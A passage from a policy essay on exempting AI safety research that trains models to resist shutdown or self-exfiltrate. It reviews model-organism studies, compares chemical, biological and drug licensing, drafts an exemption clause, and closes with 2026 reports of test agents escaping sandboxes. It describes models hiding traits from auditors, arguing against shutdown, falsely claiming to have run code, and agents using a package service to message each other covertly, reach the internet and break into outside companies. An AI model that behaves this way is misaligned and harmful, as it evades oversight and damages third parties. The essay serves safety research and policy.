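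Some trained behaviours are less persistent. De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on harmless material could erase a desirable behaviour it had learned in alignment training, while leaving its general ability intact. Persistence depends on how the model acquired the behaviour, so a claim that a new safety procedure removes shutdown resistance needs testing on models that resist shutdown.

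In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four human teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing such investigations. A model that admits its hidden behaviour when asked is a poor test, because anyone could catch it, so *AuditBench* was designed to include models that resist direct questioning. The resistance that makes them useful for testing auditors also makes it harder for a regulator's inspectors to verify what the models do.

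Other questions concern the effects of training itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with methods for training models to give consistent answers. The researchers gave models various bad traits, then applied the training and measured how the traits changed. Two of the methods reduced the exploitation of scoring flaws in 80 per cent of runs, but every method increased flattery of the user more often than it reduced it.

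### From bad advice to broad misbehaviour

The most widely used model organisms of recent years were built to study how misbehaviour arises. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect was hard to study because even the best open-weight example gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built better examples by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time and coherent ones 99 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in all nine models they tried, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters.

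These figures came from only eight questions. A reader objected that the new models had generalised less than the old ones, because the test questions mostly ask for advice and so resemble bad medical advice more closely than insecure code. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting murder was a considerable leap. Later work supports them on how widely the misalignment spreads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested medical, financial and sports model organisms on 168 prompts outside the training topics and found misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

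Others doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small changes in the training data altered it greatly. A handful of good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the data. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on harmless statements of unpopular taste, and it gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time. They also rescored one set of answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A rate of 40 per cent is far above this noise, unlike a rate of 6 per cent. An applicant who proposes to detect a small effect should therefore include a comparison model fine-tuned on something harmless and fix the scoring rules in advance.

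Emergent misalignment also suggests a way to study the origins of shutdown resistance without training for it. Researchers can train a model on something else, such as bad advice, and see whether it resists shutdown. A ban based on the purpose of the training might not cover such an experiment, though it would if the researchers chose the data because they expected resistance.

### Models built to resist shutdown

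Few published model organisms resist shutdown, and those that do resist mostly in what they say. De la Fuente and Conmy tested their model in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, including the help-desk conversation described earlier. Each lasted up to eight turns, and the model argued for staying on more strongly than the comparison models did. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned showed resistance only in single replies. No published experiment appears to have trained a model specifically to self-exfiltrate.

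The most useful example so far for judging necessity is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026). The team trained five 8-billion-parameter models, each with a different hidden trait, and a matching control for each. One model argued against its own shutdown, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. The team then tried ten known techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, generating 100 replies from every model with each technique. The models with hidden traits showed the behaviours at rates indistinguishable from those of their controls. An auditor using those techniques on a commercial model would have found nothing and might have declared it safe. Kane and colleagues would not have known that the techniques had failed if they had not planted the traits themselves.

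Kane and colleagues' alternative is to fine-tune a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and watch how readily the model picks it up, since a model that already has the tendency learns it faster. This method distinguished all five models from their controls. It also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted, one Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it had not. With 5 per cent of its trainable parameters updated, that model reached 64 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning. For two other behaviours, which an extensive search had never found in that model, the figure was zero. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

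A drafter could easily miss that this method itself involves evasion training. To check whether a model secretly resists shutdown, the auditor fine-tunes it on 450 examples of an assistant arguing against its own shutdown. Suppose the company in Case C suspected that its coding agent had a general tendency to resist, and wanted to run this test on a copy. A ban on training models to resist shutdown would forbid the test but allow the agent to stay on sale.

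### Instructed models, harmless traits and small models

Instructing a model to misbehave takes less work than training it to and leaves the weights unchanged, but it imitates a hidden trait poorly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that trained models displayed a trait in the wrong context 0.14 per cent of the time on average, and never more than 1 per cent, while models instructed to display it did so up to 12.5 per cent of the time. Anyone testing whether auditors can find a well-hidden tendency would therefore have reason to train it into a model. An instruction may be enough for measuring whether a model can copy its weights, or whether a firewall stops it.

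In the same study, Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a trait affects how easily others can find it by examining the model's internal workings. This did not require a dangerous trait, and they used false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. An applicant who wants to compare training methods or debug a new detection tool could also use harmless traits, and train a model to evade only for the final check. That check may still be necessary, because the study found that ease of detection varied with the trait. Results for a harmless trait may therefore not hold for shutdown resistance.

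Small models are often adequate for studying behaviour that consists of what a model writes. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on five other models. Across all eight behaviours, 72 per cent of the datasets had the intended effect on all five models, and 82 per cent had it on the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, only 53 per cent worked on all five. So a researcher can usually start with a small model, but cannot assume that a null result there will hold for a large one.

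### The argument over building them at all

The case for model organisms rests on researchers knowing which traits were planted, and the experiment by Kane and colleagues is strong evidence for that case. There is now also evidence for the objection that planted traits may differ from natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models by seven methods, with the strength of each trait closely matched across most of them, and tried to detect the traits with four techniques. Their success varied greatly with the training method. Traits were often harder to find when they were added during a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, than when they were added afterwards, as is usual. A detector that works on the usual model organisms may therefore do worse on real flaws.

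A crude organism might also make a detection technique look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 19 of those models and found that one technique worked better on the models that had kept more of their original abilities. Organisms are still useful despite both results, since each concerns a flaw that researchers can measure and reduce. But both results support the 2023 advice to make organisms by several methods, so an exemption that allowed only one model per project would limit the number of evasive models but make the research less informative.

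Gupta and colleagues note that resistance to shutdown may come from unclear instructions, playing a role, a habit of finishing tasks or a real internal goal, and that the behaviour alone does not show which. Training a model to resist does not by itself solve this problem, because researchers know what they rewarded but not necessarily what the model learned. An application to test a detector of resistance is therefore easier to justify than one to find out what an AI system with a survival instinct is like.

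The decision also depends on how dangerous the model itself would be. One critic, who would rather rely on theory, compared building misaligned models to prepare for misalignment with testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The comparison fits some experiments much better than others, because a bomb test sets off the feared weapon at full strength. A 4-billion-parameter model that recommends keeping itself on a help desk is far from what people fear, and commercial models already go further in resisting shutdown. But a frontier model that has practised breaking out of networks is close to what people fear, and anyone who stole its weights would have it too. Theory cannot fully replace either experiment, because an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a particular detector works on a particular model.

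The comparison also draws attention to how models and data from research spread. The 2023 proposal for model organisms included a promise not to release the results, but researchers who made no such promise have since published theirs. Turner and colleagues released their models and data, and Ye and colleagues released 6,575 datasets, including those that make models resist shutdown. After readers warned that future models might learn from the data if automated tools collected it from the web, Turner and colleagues moved their files into compressed archives. The likely harm from these releases is small, but it would not be small if the released model were skilled at escaping.

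### Applying the test to Cases A and B

Whether Case A needs a resistant model depends on what the researchers want to learn. If they only want to show that training can make a 14-billion-parameter model resist shutdown, they should not get an exemption, because existing experiments make the result fairly predictable and nobody would act differently after learning it.

If the researchers are instead building a monitor that reads records of an agent's work and flags interference with shutdown, they can get examples of interference from ordinary models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench 2, which is about 350 examples from one open-weight model. The researchers would have to sort these records because some show only cautious refusals or delays, but using them is still easier to justify than training a new evasive model.

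The answer changes if the researchers want to find a tendency that appears only in circumstances the auditor has not thought of, or to check that a safety procedure removes it, because they then need to know for certain which models have the tendency. A harmless trait would be enough for early trials but not for the final claim about shutdown. If that claim concerns agents that act, the existing model organisms would not be enough either, because they only produce arguments. Case A passes if the researchers explain why they need 14 billion parameters when others have used 4 or 8 billion, and if they train a matching control and preferably several resistant models made by different methods. A good reason for the larger size would be that smaller models handle the toy computer too badly for anyone to tell resistance from incompetence.

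Case B is harder to justify, because the developer can test much of its defences without an evasive model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes testing a detector for smuggled weights with four ordinary models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers simulated the leak themselves and compared each leaking run with an innocent run on the same prompts. The developer can also have human experts attack the network, or instruct its own frontier model to do so. The results of Air and colleagues suggest that such a model would be a capable opponent.

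The developer's best reply is that an instructed model may not try its hardest. It might refuse, give up early or lack practice at the task, and defences that stop it might fail against a model that training had made persistent and skilful. This is a serious argument, but no published result supports or refutes it, since nobody appears to have compared an instructed model with one trained to self-exfiltrate. The developer could make that comparison with a much weaker model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, which already succeeds at replication often enough for an improvement to show up. The developer could train it in the same simulated network, with the same defences.

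If training adds little to the smaller model's success, the developer has no evidence that it needs 10^23 FLOP of escape practice on a frontier model. If training adds a lot, the case for going further is stronger, but a result from a 27-billion-parameter model would not show how far a frontier model could get. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can test the most dangerous properties realistically, so this may remain unknown. But if the smaller model got past the defences, it would also show where they are weak, and the developer should repair them before training a stronger model.

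## Drafting the exemption

An experiment that passes the necessity test still needs a law that permits it. Drafters can copy little from AI law, but other fields have long allowed some dangerous work under strict rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, limits how much of the most tightly controlled chemicals a country may make. US biology policy requires review of risky experiments before the government funds them, and US drug law licenses individual researchers. US prosecutors have promised not to charge people who test computer security in good faith.

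### A cap on quantity at declared sites

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals that, according to UK government guidance (2016), have little or no use outside weapons. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* still lets member countries produce or hold them, but only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or "protective" purposes. Protective purposes cover work on defences such as gas masks and detectors. The types and quantities must be strictly limited to what these purposes justify. A country may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

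Below that ceiling, the rules depend on how much a site makes:

- Most production takes place at a "single small-scale facility", which the country's own government approves. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total.
- One other approved facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Other approved facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
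- Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals have no duty to declare the work and receive no routine inspections. They may not do protective work.

A country must describe a new facility to the treaty's Technical Secretariat at least 180 days before it opens, and must give the same notice of planned changes. Every year it declares what each facility made, used and stored, and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit the declared facilities and monitor them with instruments. A country may transfer the chemicals only to another member, normally after both have given 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to another country.

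An AI exemption could adopt most of this structure. The smallest experiments would need little or no paperwork, larger ones would need approval, and nobody could pass on an evasive model without permission. Case B, in which a developer trains a frontier model to escape in order to test the developer's own defences, is protective work in the treaty's sense. The treaty allows such work only at approved sites, even when the amounts are tiny and the purpose is entirely defensive.

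The notice periods would be too long for AI research. Fine-tuning the model in Case A takes 35 minutes, and researchers often choose the next run after seeing the results of the last one. If they had to wait 180 days before each change, a project of ten runs would take about five years.

### What could replace the tonne

A limit in tonnes is useful for chemicals because the harm a chemical can do grows roughly with its mass, nobody can double a stock by copying it, and inspectors can estimate a plant's output from its equipment. No measure of an AI model has all three properties.

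Parameter count is the easiest measure to check, since an inspector can read it from the model's files. But models with the same number of parameters become more capable each year. A parameter limit that excluded dangerous models in 2023 would let in Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated itself as often as GPT-5.4 in Air and colleagues' tests.

An advantage of FLOP is that researchers can calculate it before they start. But it measures only the amount of computation, and the same 8 × 10^17 FLOP could teach a model to argue against shutdown or to edit the script that shuts it down. Researchers can make a model more effective without any more training computation by giving it better tools. A FLOP limit also needs a rule on whether the original training counts, and Scher and colleagues' thresholds don't include one.

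A limit based on measured capability tracks the danger most closely. Its main drawback is that nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. Applicants who want to stay under the limit also have a reason not to test thoroughly, and a model trained to evade may score badly because the training damaged it or because it has learned to hide what it can do.

The number of copies is the worst guide to risk, even though it most resembles a stock of chemicals. Ten copies on one secure computer are hardly more dangerous than one. A thief who steals one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as the available computers will run, which is not possible with a stolen gram of nerve agent. The count is still useful as an inventory, because an authority needs to know where the copies are to tell whether one is missing.

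Drafters could instead cap the number of chips at an exempt site, much as the treaty limits reaction vessels. At the speed assumed for the three cases, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could complete Case B's 10^23 FLOP in about six months, if the model fitted in their memory. A chip cap therefore slows a project and gives people time to notice it, but it does not limit what the project can eventually produce.

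A workable rule needs at least two of these measures. The regulator can use FLOP to sort applications before training starts, then use a capability test to decide whether the project may continue once a model exists.

### Review before the experiment

Biologists sometimes alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or infects a new host, hoping to learn which natural strains might do the same. This is called gain-of-function research, and it resembles evasion training because the researchers create the hazard they want to study. The US government has tried two different ways of reviewing gain-of-function research.

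In 2017 the U.S. government issued guidance telling federal departments to review proposals before funding them if the research was expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Reviewers asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In 2024 a single framework replaced this guidance and two older policies on research open to misuse. Under both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 framework, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought it worth the risk.

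In May 2025, just before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function and called for a new policy within months. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still appeared to be funding risky virology. The U.S. government published the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The NIH announced it to researchers eight days later in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

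The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body reviews proposals that could fall into that category, and normally has 90 days to make sure that they do not. The researchers' risk plan must show how they will avoid producing the dangerous result, and the policy explicitly rules out using the plan to permit that result. Some infectious-disease experts have warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

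A review of this kind would be useless for model organisms if the ban covered every model that resists shutdown and reviewers could approve only models that do not. Researchers intend model organisms to resist, so reviewers would have to refuse every application. An AI exemption needs to let reviewers approve a hazard when the knowledge is worth the risk, as the 2017 and 2024 rules did.

The definition in the 2026 policy is more helpful. Research is dangerous gain-of-function only if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, *and* could have significant negative consequences for society. A ban on evasion training that had the same two conditions would exclude Case A, because a small model with a pretend off switch has the trait but could hardly harm society. It would still cover Case B. AI drafters could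 also borrow the policy's definition of potential, which requires that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood and so excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Under the policy, researchers classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project raises no concern. If work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violations can make a researcher or institution ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

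These penalties do little to restrain anyone who does not need federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain listed agents and toxins. The new policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and its drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The gap would be far larger in AI, because private companies pay for most frontier training. An AI exemption therefore has to be part of the law that contains the ban, with conditions that apply regardless of who funds the research.

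A ban on evasion training should not take effect until the authority that approves exemptions can accept applications, because researchers cannot use the exemption before then. The 2025 suspension, for example, stays in force until the review body exists and departments have issued their own guidance. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 16 January 2027 for the guidance, so even if both were met, some researchers would have waited more than 20 months from the original order.

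### Licences for named researchers

US law puts drugs such as heroin and LSD in Schedule I, the most restricted class, but scientists may study them if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). *Research protocols*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), requires applicants to submit a protocol with the investigator's name and qualifications, the purpose of the work, the amount of each drug, the location, and the security measures that will prevent diversion. Researchers who want a larger amount must request it. To go beyond the approved research, they must submit a supplemental protocol, which officials process like a new one.

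Most of these items would also work in an application for AI research, with model weights in place of drugs. But machine-learning researchers change their plans more often than a supplemental protocol allows for. A licence should set limits, such as the total computation and the most capable model they may use, and let the licence holder choose the individual experiments.

The review rule sets short deadlines for approval. In FindLaw's January 2025 text, the DEA has 7 days to forward an application to the health department, which has 21 days to judge the applicant and the protocol. The DEA has 10 days to issue the certificate. If officials miss these deadlines, the rule only requires them to tell the applicant in writing.

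Congress has since tried to speed up the process. Under the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), a researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can start certain projects 30 days after sending a notice. The projects must have funding from one of three federal departments, take place within one, or involve a drug that already has permission for human trials. New applicants for such projects must get either a registration or a formal order explaining the proposed refusal within 45 days. The Act also has provisions that would suit a small AI laboratory:

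- colleagues can work under one person's registration if that person accepts responsibility for what they do with the drug;
- a registered researcher can make small quantities of a drug for the project without a separate manufacturing licence;
- if the government adds a substance to Schedule I while a registered researcher is already studying it, the work can continue provided the researcher applies within 90 days.

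The second is essential in AI because making the model is usually most of the experiment. The third would protect projects already under way when a ban on evasion training took effect.

Putting the Act into practice has been slower. According to *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, the Justice Department missed the January 2026 deadline for setting up the faster process. Three senators who had sponsored the law wrote to ask the department when it would comply and what it was doing about repeated site inspections and multiple registrations within the same institution. An AI statute could avoid depending on officials to meet deadlines by letting low-risk work begin automatically when a notice period ends.

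Drug licensing also depends on scarcity. A researcher under the new procedure may possess only the amounts named in the notice and has to get the drug from a supplier. An AI researcher can download an open-weight model, turn it into a model organism and copy the result without any supplier knowing. An AI licence can therefore establish who is responsible, but it cannot control supply in the same way.

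### Protection for good faith

A safe harbour protects people who follow stated rules, without requiring them to apply first. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make such systems safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a device's owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

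The protection is limited. Orin Kerr, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that a defendant cannot get a charge dismissed by showing that the work was good-faith research, and that the computer's owner can still sue. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that prosecutors must follow the policy but may see the facts differently from a well-intentioned researcher. An exemption from an AI training ban should therefore be a defence that a court must consider, especially if the penalty could be many years in prison.

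AI researchers have asked for similar protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their publicly released models in good faith. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a related attempt to get an exemption from US copyright law's ban on circumventing access controls. Officials refused, partly because they thought common methods, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, did not break the law anyway. That reasoning helps people who use those methods, but people who use other methods still have no safe harbour.

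HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, publishes a standard promise of this kind, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own AI systems, and to waive conflicting terms of service. The statement covers "accessing or using" a system to look for flaws, but not building a dangerous system, and it binds only the organisation that makes the promise. A researcher could rely on it to test whether that organisation's agent resists shutdown, but not to train a model that does.

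Good faith should be enough to exempt testing existing models and instructing them to misbehave, but for evasion training it should be one condition among several. Testing an existing system does not add a new hazard, so a court can usually decide afterwards whether the tester acted properly. Evasion training can produce a model skilled at escaping, and the developer's good intentions do not make that model any safer. Even if the developer in Case B is acting in good faith, its model could still get out.

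### A model clause

The following clause is the author's illustration and does not come from any bill or treaty. It assumes a national law that bans evasion training, an authority that administers the ban, and a standard test in which a model tries to install a working copy of itself on another machine. The figures in the clause are starting points for argument.

1. *Purpose.* An eligible body may carry out evasion training to learn how shutdown resistance or self-exfiltration arises, or to test a way of detecting, removing or containing it, if no ordinary, harmless or less capable model would answer the question. Nobody may sell or deploy the resulting model, or use it to train a model for sale other than one that detects evasion.
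2. *Eligible bodies.* A university, company, charity or public body is eligible if it names an investigator who takes responsibility for everyone on the project. An independent researcher may work under an eligible body.
3. *Capability ceiling for notified projects.* A body may start 14 days after notifying the authority, unless the authority objects in writing, if:
   - all new training in the project totals no more than 10^20 FLOP;
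   - the starting model has failed all of 60 attempts at the standard test, and each trained model does the same before further use;
   - the models run in an environment with no outside connection.
4. *Approval of other projects.* Any other project needs the authority's approval and an inspected site. Within 60 days the authority must approve it or give written reasons for refusal, which the applicant may appeal. The authority must refuse if independent reviewers see a non-trivial likelihood that the model could escape from the site. It may require training to pause at set levels of capability, and one approval may cover repeated use of the same method.
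5. *Reporting.* The body must report every year which models it holds and where. If a model exceeds a limit or acts outside its environment, or if weights go missing, the body must stop work and tell the authority within 24 hours. A prompt and honest report does not by itself end protection.
6. *Expiry.* A notification lasts two years and an approval one. The body must then delete the trained weights unless the authority renews the permission. The authority must review the figures in paragraph 3 every year.
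7. *Loss of protection.* A body or investigator loses protection by knowingly misleading the authority, by continuing after a limit has been exceeded, or by releasing weights without permission. Colleagues who neither knew nor should have known keep it. Anyone charged under the ban may rely on this exemption in court.
8. *Existing projects.* A project under way when the ban takes effect may continue if the body applies within 90 days, until the authority decides.

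The ceiling in paragraph 3 concerns replication even when the experiment is about shutdown, because cutting the power still stops a model that cannot copy itself. If a model can spread to other machines, the researchers running the experiment may be unable to stop it.

A model that succeeds at a fraction *p* of attempts will fail all 60, and so pass the test, with probability (1 − *p*)^60. At a success rate of 5 per cent this is about 0.046, or less than one time in 20. A model that succeeds 33 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did, would have practically no chance of passing, but one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would pass more often than not. A body that hopes to pass could also choose poor tools for the test, so the authority should specify the tools as well as the task. Testing the starting model helps too, because nobody has yet trained it to evade.

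The limit of 10^20 FLOP allows about 120 training runs the size of Case A, or roughly three days on one chip. That is enough for several resistant models, a control for each and many failed attempts.

### Cases A and B under the clause

Suppose the researchers in Case A want to know whether a new safety procedure removes shutdown resistance from agents. They plan to train five resistant models using different methods, plus a matching control for each. The ten runs would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit. If the 14-billion-parameter starting model fails all 60 attempts at replication, the researchers can send a notice and begin two weeks later. If it succeeds even once, they must apply for approval or find a weaker model.

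Unlike Turner and colleagues, the researchers could not publish the weights without permission. The authority would have little reason to refuse permission for a model that only argues for staying on, and more reason if the model had learned to disable shutdown scripts. If the researchers only wanted to show that training can produce resistance, paragraph 1 would exclude them. But the authority might not notice, since it has only 14 days to read a notice and may receive hundreds. The draft has this weakness because it lets small projects start quickly.

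Case B exceeds the FLOP limit a thousandfold, and a frontier model would almost certainly fail the replication condition, so the developer has to seek approval. The developer cannot currently show that an instructed model would be inadequate, so the application will probably be refused, or approved only for the smaller comparison with Qwen3.6-27B. That comparison also needs approval, because Qwen3.6-27B already replicates too often for a notified project.

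If that stage showed that escape training made a large difference, the developer could apply again for the frontier model. Paragraph 4 would then require reviewers to refuse if they doubted that the developer's defences would hold, but the developer wants to run the experiment because it has that doubt itself. It could solve this by testing its defences inside a separate facility with no outside connection, which would still contain a model that got past them. If it could not build such a facility, paragraph 4 would rightly stop the project.

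The clause does not help the maker of the agent in Case C, which has no research purpose. It would affect an auditor who wanted to use Kane and colleagues' method on that agent, because the method involves evasion training. If the agent runs on a frontier model, the audit needs approval, which could take 60 days while customers kept using the agent. Paragraph 4 therefore lets one approval cover repeated use of a method, so an auditing firm could get approval in advance and start work as soon as a client called.

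### Few licensed sites or many small ones

The strictest alternative to this clause would permit evasion training only at a handful of licensed sites, much as the chemical treaty concentrates production in one facility per country. Someone could steal an evasive model from any site that holds one. Good security is expensive, and an authority can inspect five sites far more thoroughly than five hundred. Enforcement would also be simpler, because evasion training anywhere else would be illegal regardless of thresholds or purposes.

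These reasons are decisive for a project like Case B. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so the rule would exclude hardly anyone, and a single stolen copy could do serious damage.

They are much weaker for Case A. At $3 per chip-hour, its fine-tuning costs less than $2, and a thief would gain little from the model, since anyone with the same open weights could make another in an afternoon. Travelling to a licensed site, or building one, would cost thousands of times more than the experiment, so most university groups would study something else. Longpre and colleagues saw a mild version of this among people who tested commercial models. Uncertainty about how companies would react gave some of them an incentive to choose safer but less important subjects.

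Restricting the work to a few sites would also affect whose questions get answered. The most likely licence holders are the large AI companies, which already have secure facilities and frontier models. They would then control most of the evidence about whether their own safeguards work. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting into its access programmes, and that outsiders without such connections might not hear back. Using fewer sites would also reduce some of the variety in model organisms that the research needs.

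The best argument for the strict version is that nobody can guarantee that small projects will stay small. A group might give notice of one experiment and run another, or several groups might divide a larger project between them. The chemical treaty accepts a comparable risk by exempting laboratories that produce less than 100 g a year from its declarations and inspections. That risk is tolerable because 99 g of a nerve agent, though deadly, is far from an arsenal. In AI, the risk is tolerable only while models below the ceiling cannot spread by themselves, so the clause makes replication the test and requires even the smallest projects to give notice.

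The ceiling will restrict small groups more as models improve. A 14-billion-parameter model released in 2028 may pass the replication test easily, and a group that wanted to study it would need approval and an inspected site. The group could keep using models from 2026, whose weights will still be available, but its results would apply less and less to the systems people were using by then. Licensed sites should therefore have to reserve some capacity for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that AI companies let universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets a research account. These institutions could also decide who gets time at a licensed site, so that a company could not turn away the people most likely to find fault with it.

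## Containing a model trained to escape

The model clause above requires a disconnected environment for small projects and an inspected site for all others, but someone still has to decide how to design them. The right design depends on how strongly the AI model tends to try to escape and how capable it is of succeeding.

### Tendency multiplied by ability

Let *t* be the chance that a model tries to escape during one run, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Over *n* runs, the expected number of escapes is *n* × *t* × *s*. Suppose the resistant model in Case A tries in nine runs out of ten, but is so weak that only one attempt in ten million would succeed. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of escapes is 0.00009. The model's strong tendency to try hardly matters because it has almost no ability to succeed.

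Case B involves far more runs. If its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and each run lasts a million tokens, generating a run and learning from it take about eight operations per parameter per token. The budget of 10^23 FLOP is then enough for about 125,000 runs. Suppose an ordinary frontier model would try to leave its environment in one of every 1,000 runs, and would succeed once in 1,000 tries. The expected number of escapes over 125,000 runs is then 0.125. If training raises the rate of tries to nine runs in ten and changes nothing else, the expected number of escapes rises to about 112.

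These probabilities are invented, and the formula probably understates the risk in Case B, because training a model to escape should make it better at escaping as well as more likely to try, and once one agent finds a way out, all the others may be able to use it. Risk also depends on the damage an escape could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. An escaped copy of the model in Case A could do little that its publicly available parent could not.

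### What got out in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and most had no permitted way to communicate with one another. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the service to post messages to one another and to get onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to their test, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In *Brief independent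 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents involved, in separate sandboxes.

OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, a team there saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant those observations were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

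The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model got into a real company's database. Another published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

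In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also paused its cybersecurity tests while it added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it set conditions for outside testers. In October, after reporting further incidents with minor effects, it decided to disconnect all its internal evaluations from the internet until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

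Meta's case had the same cause. Its Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems after Irregular accidentally left it with internet access, according to Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular discovered the breach, told Meta, and promised a paper on safe containment. Meta promised a full retrospective. Less than four weeks before the disclosure, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had rated the model's loss-of-control capabilities "moderate or lower". The model didn't need special escape capabilities because it already had internet access.

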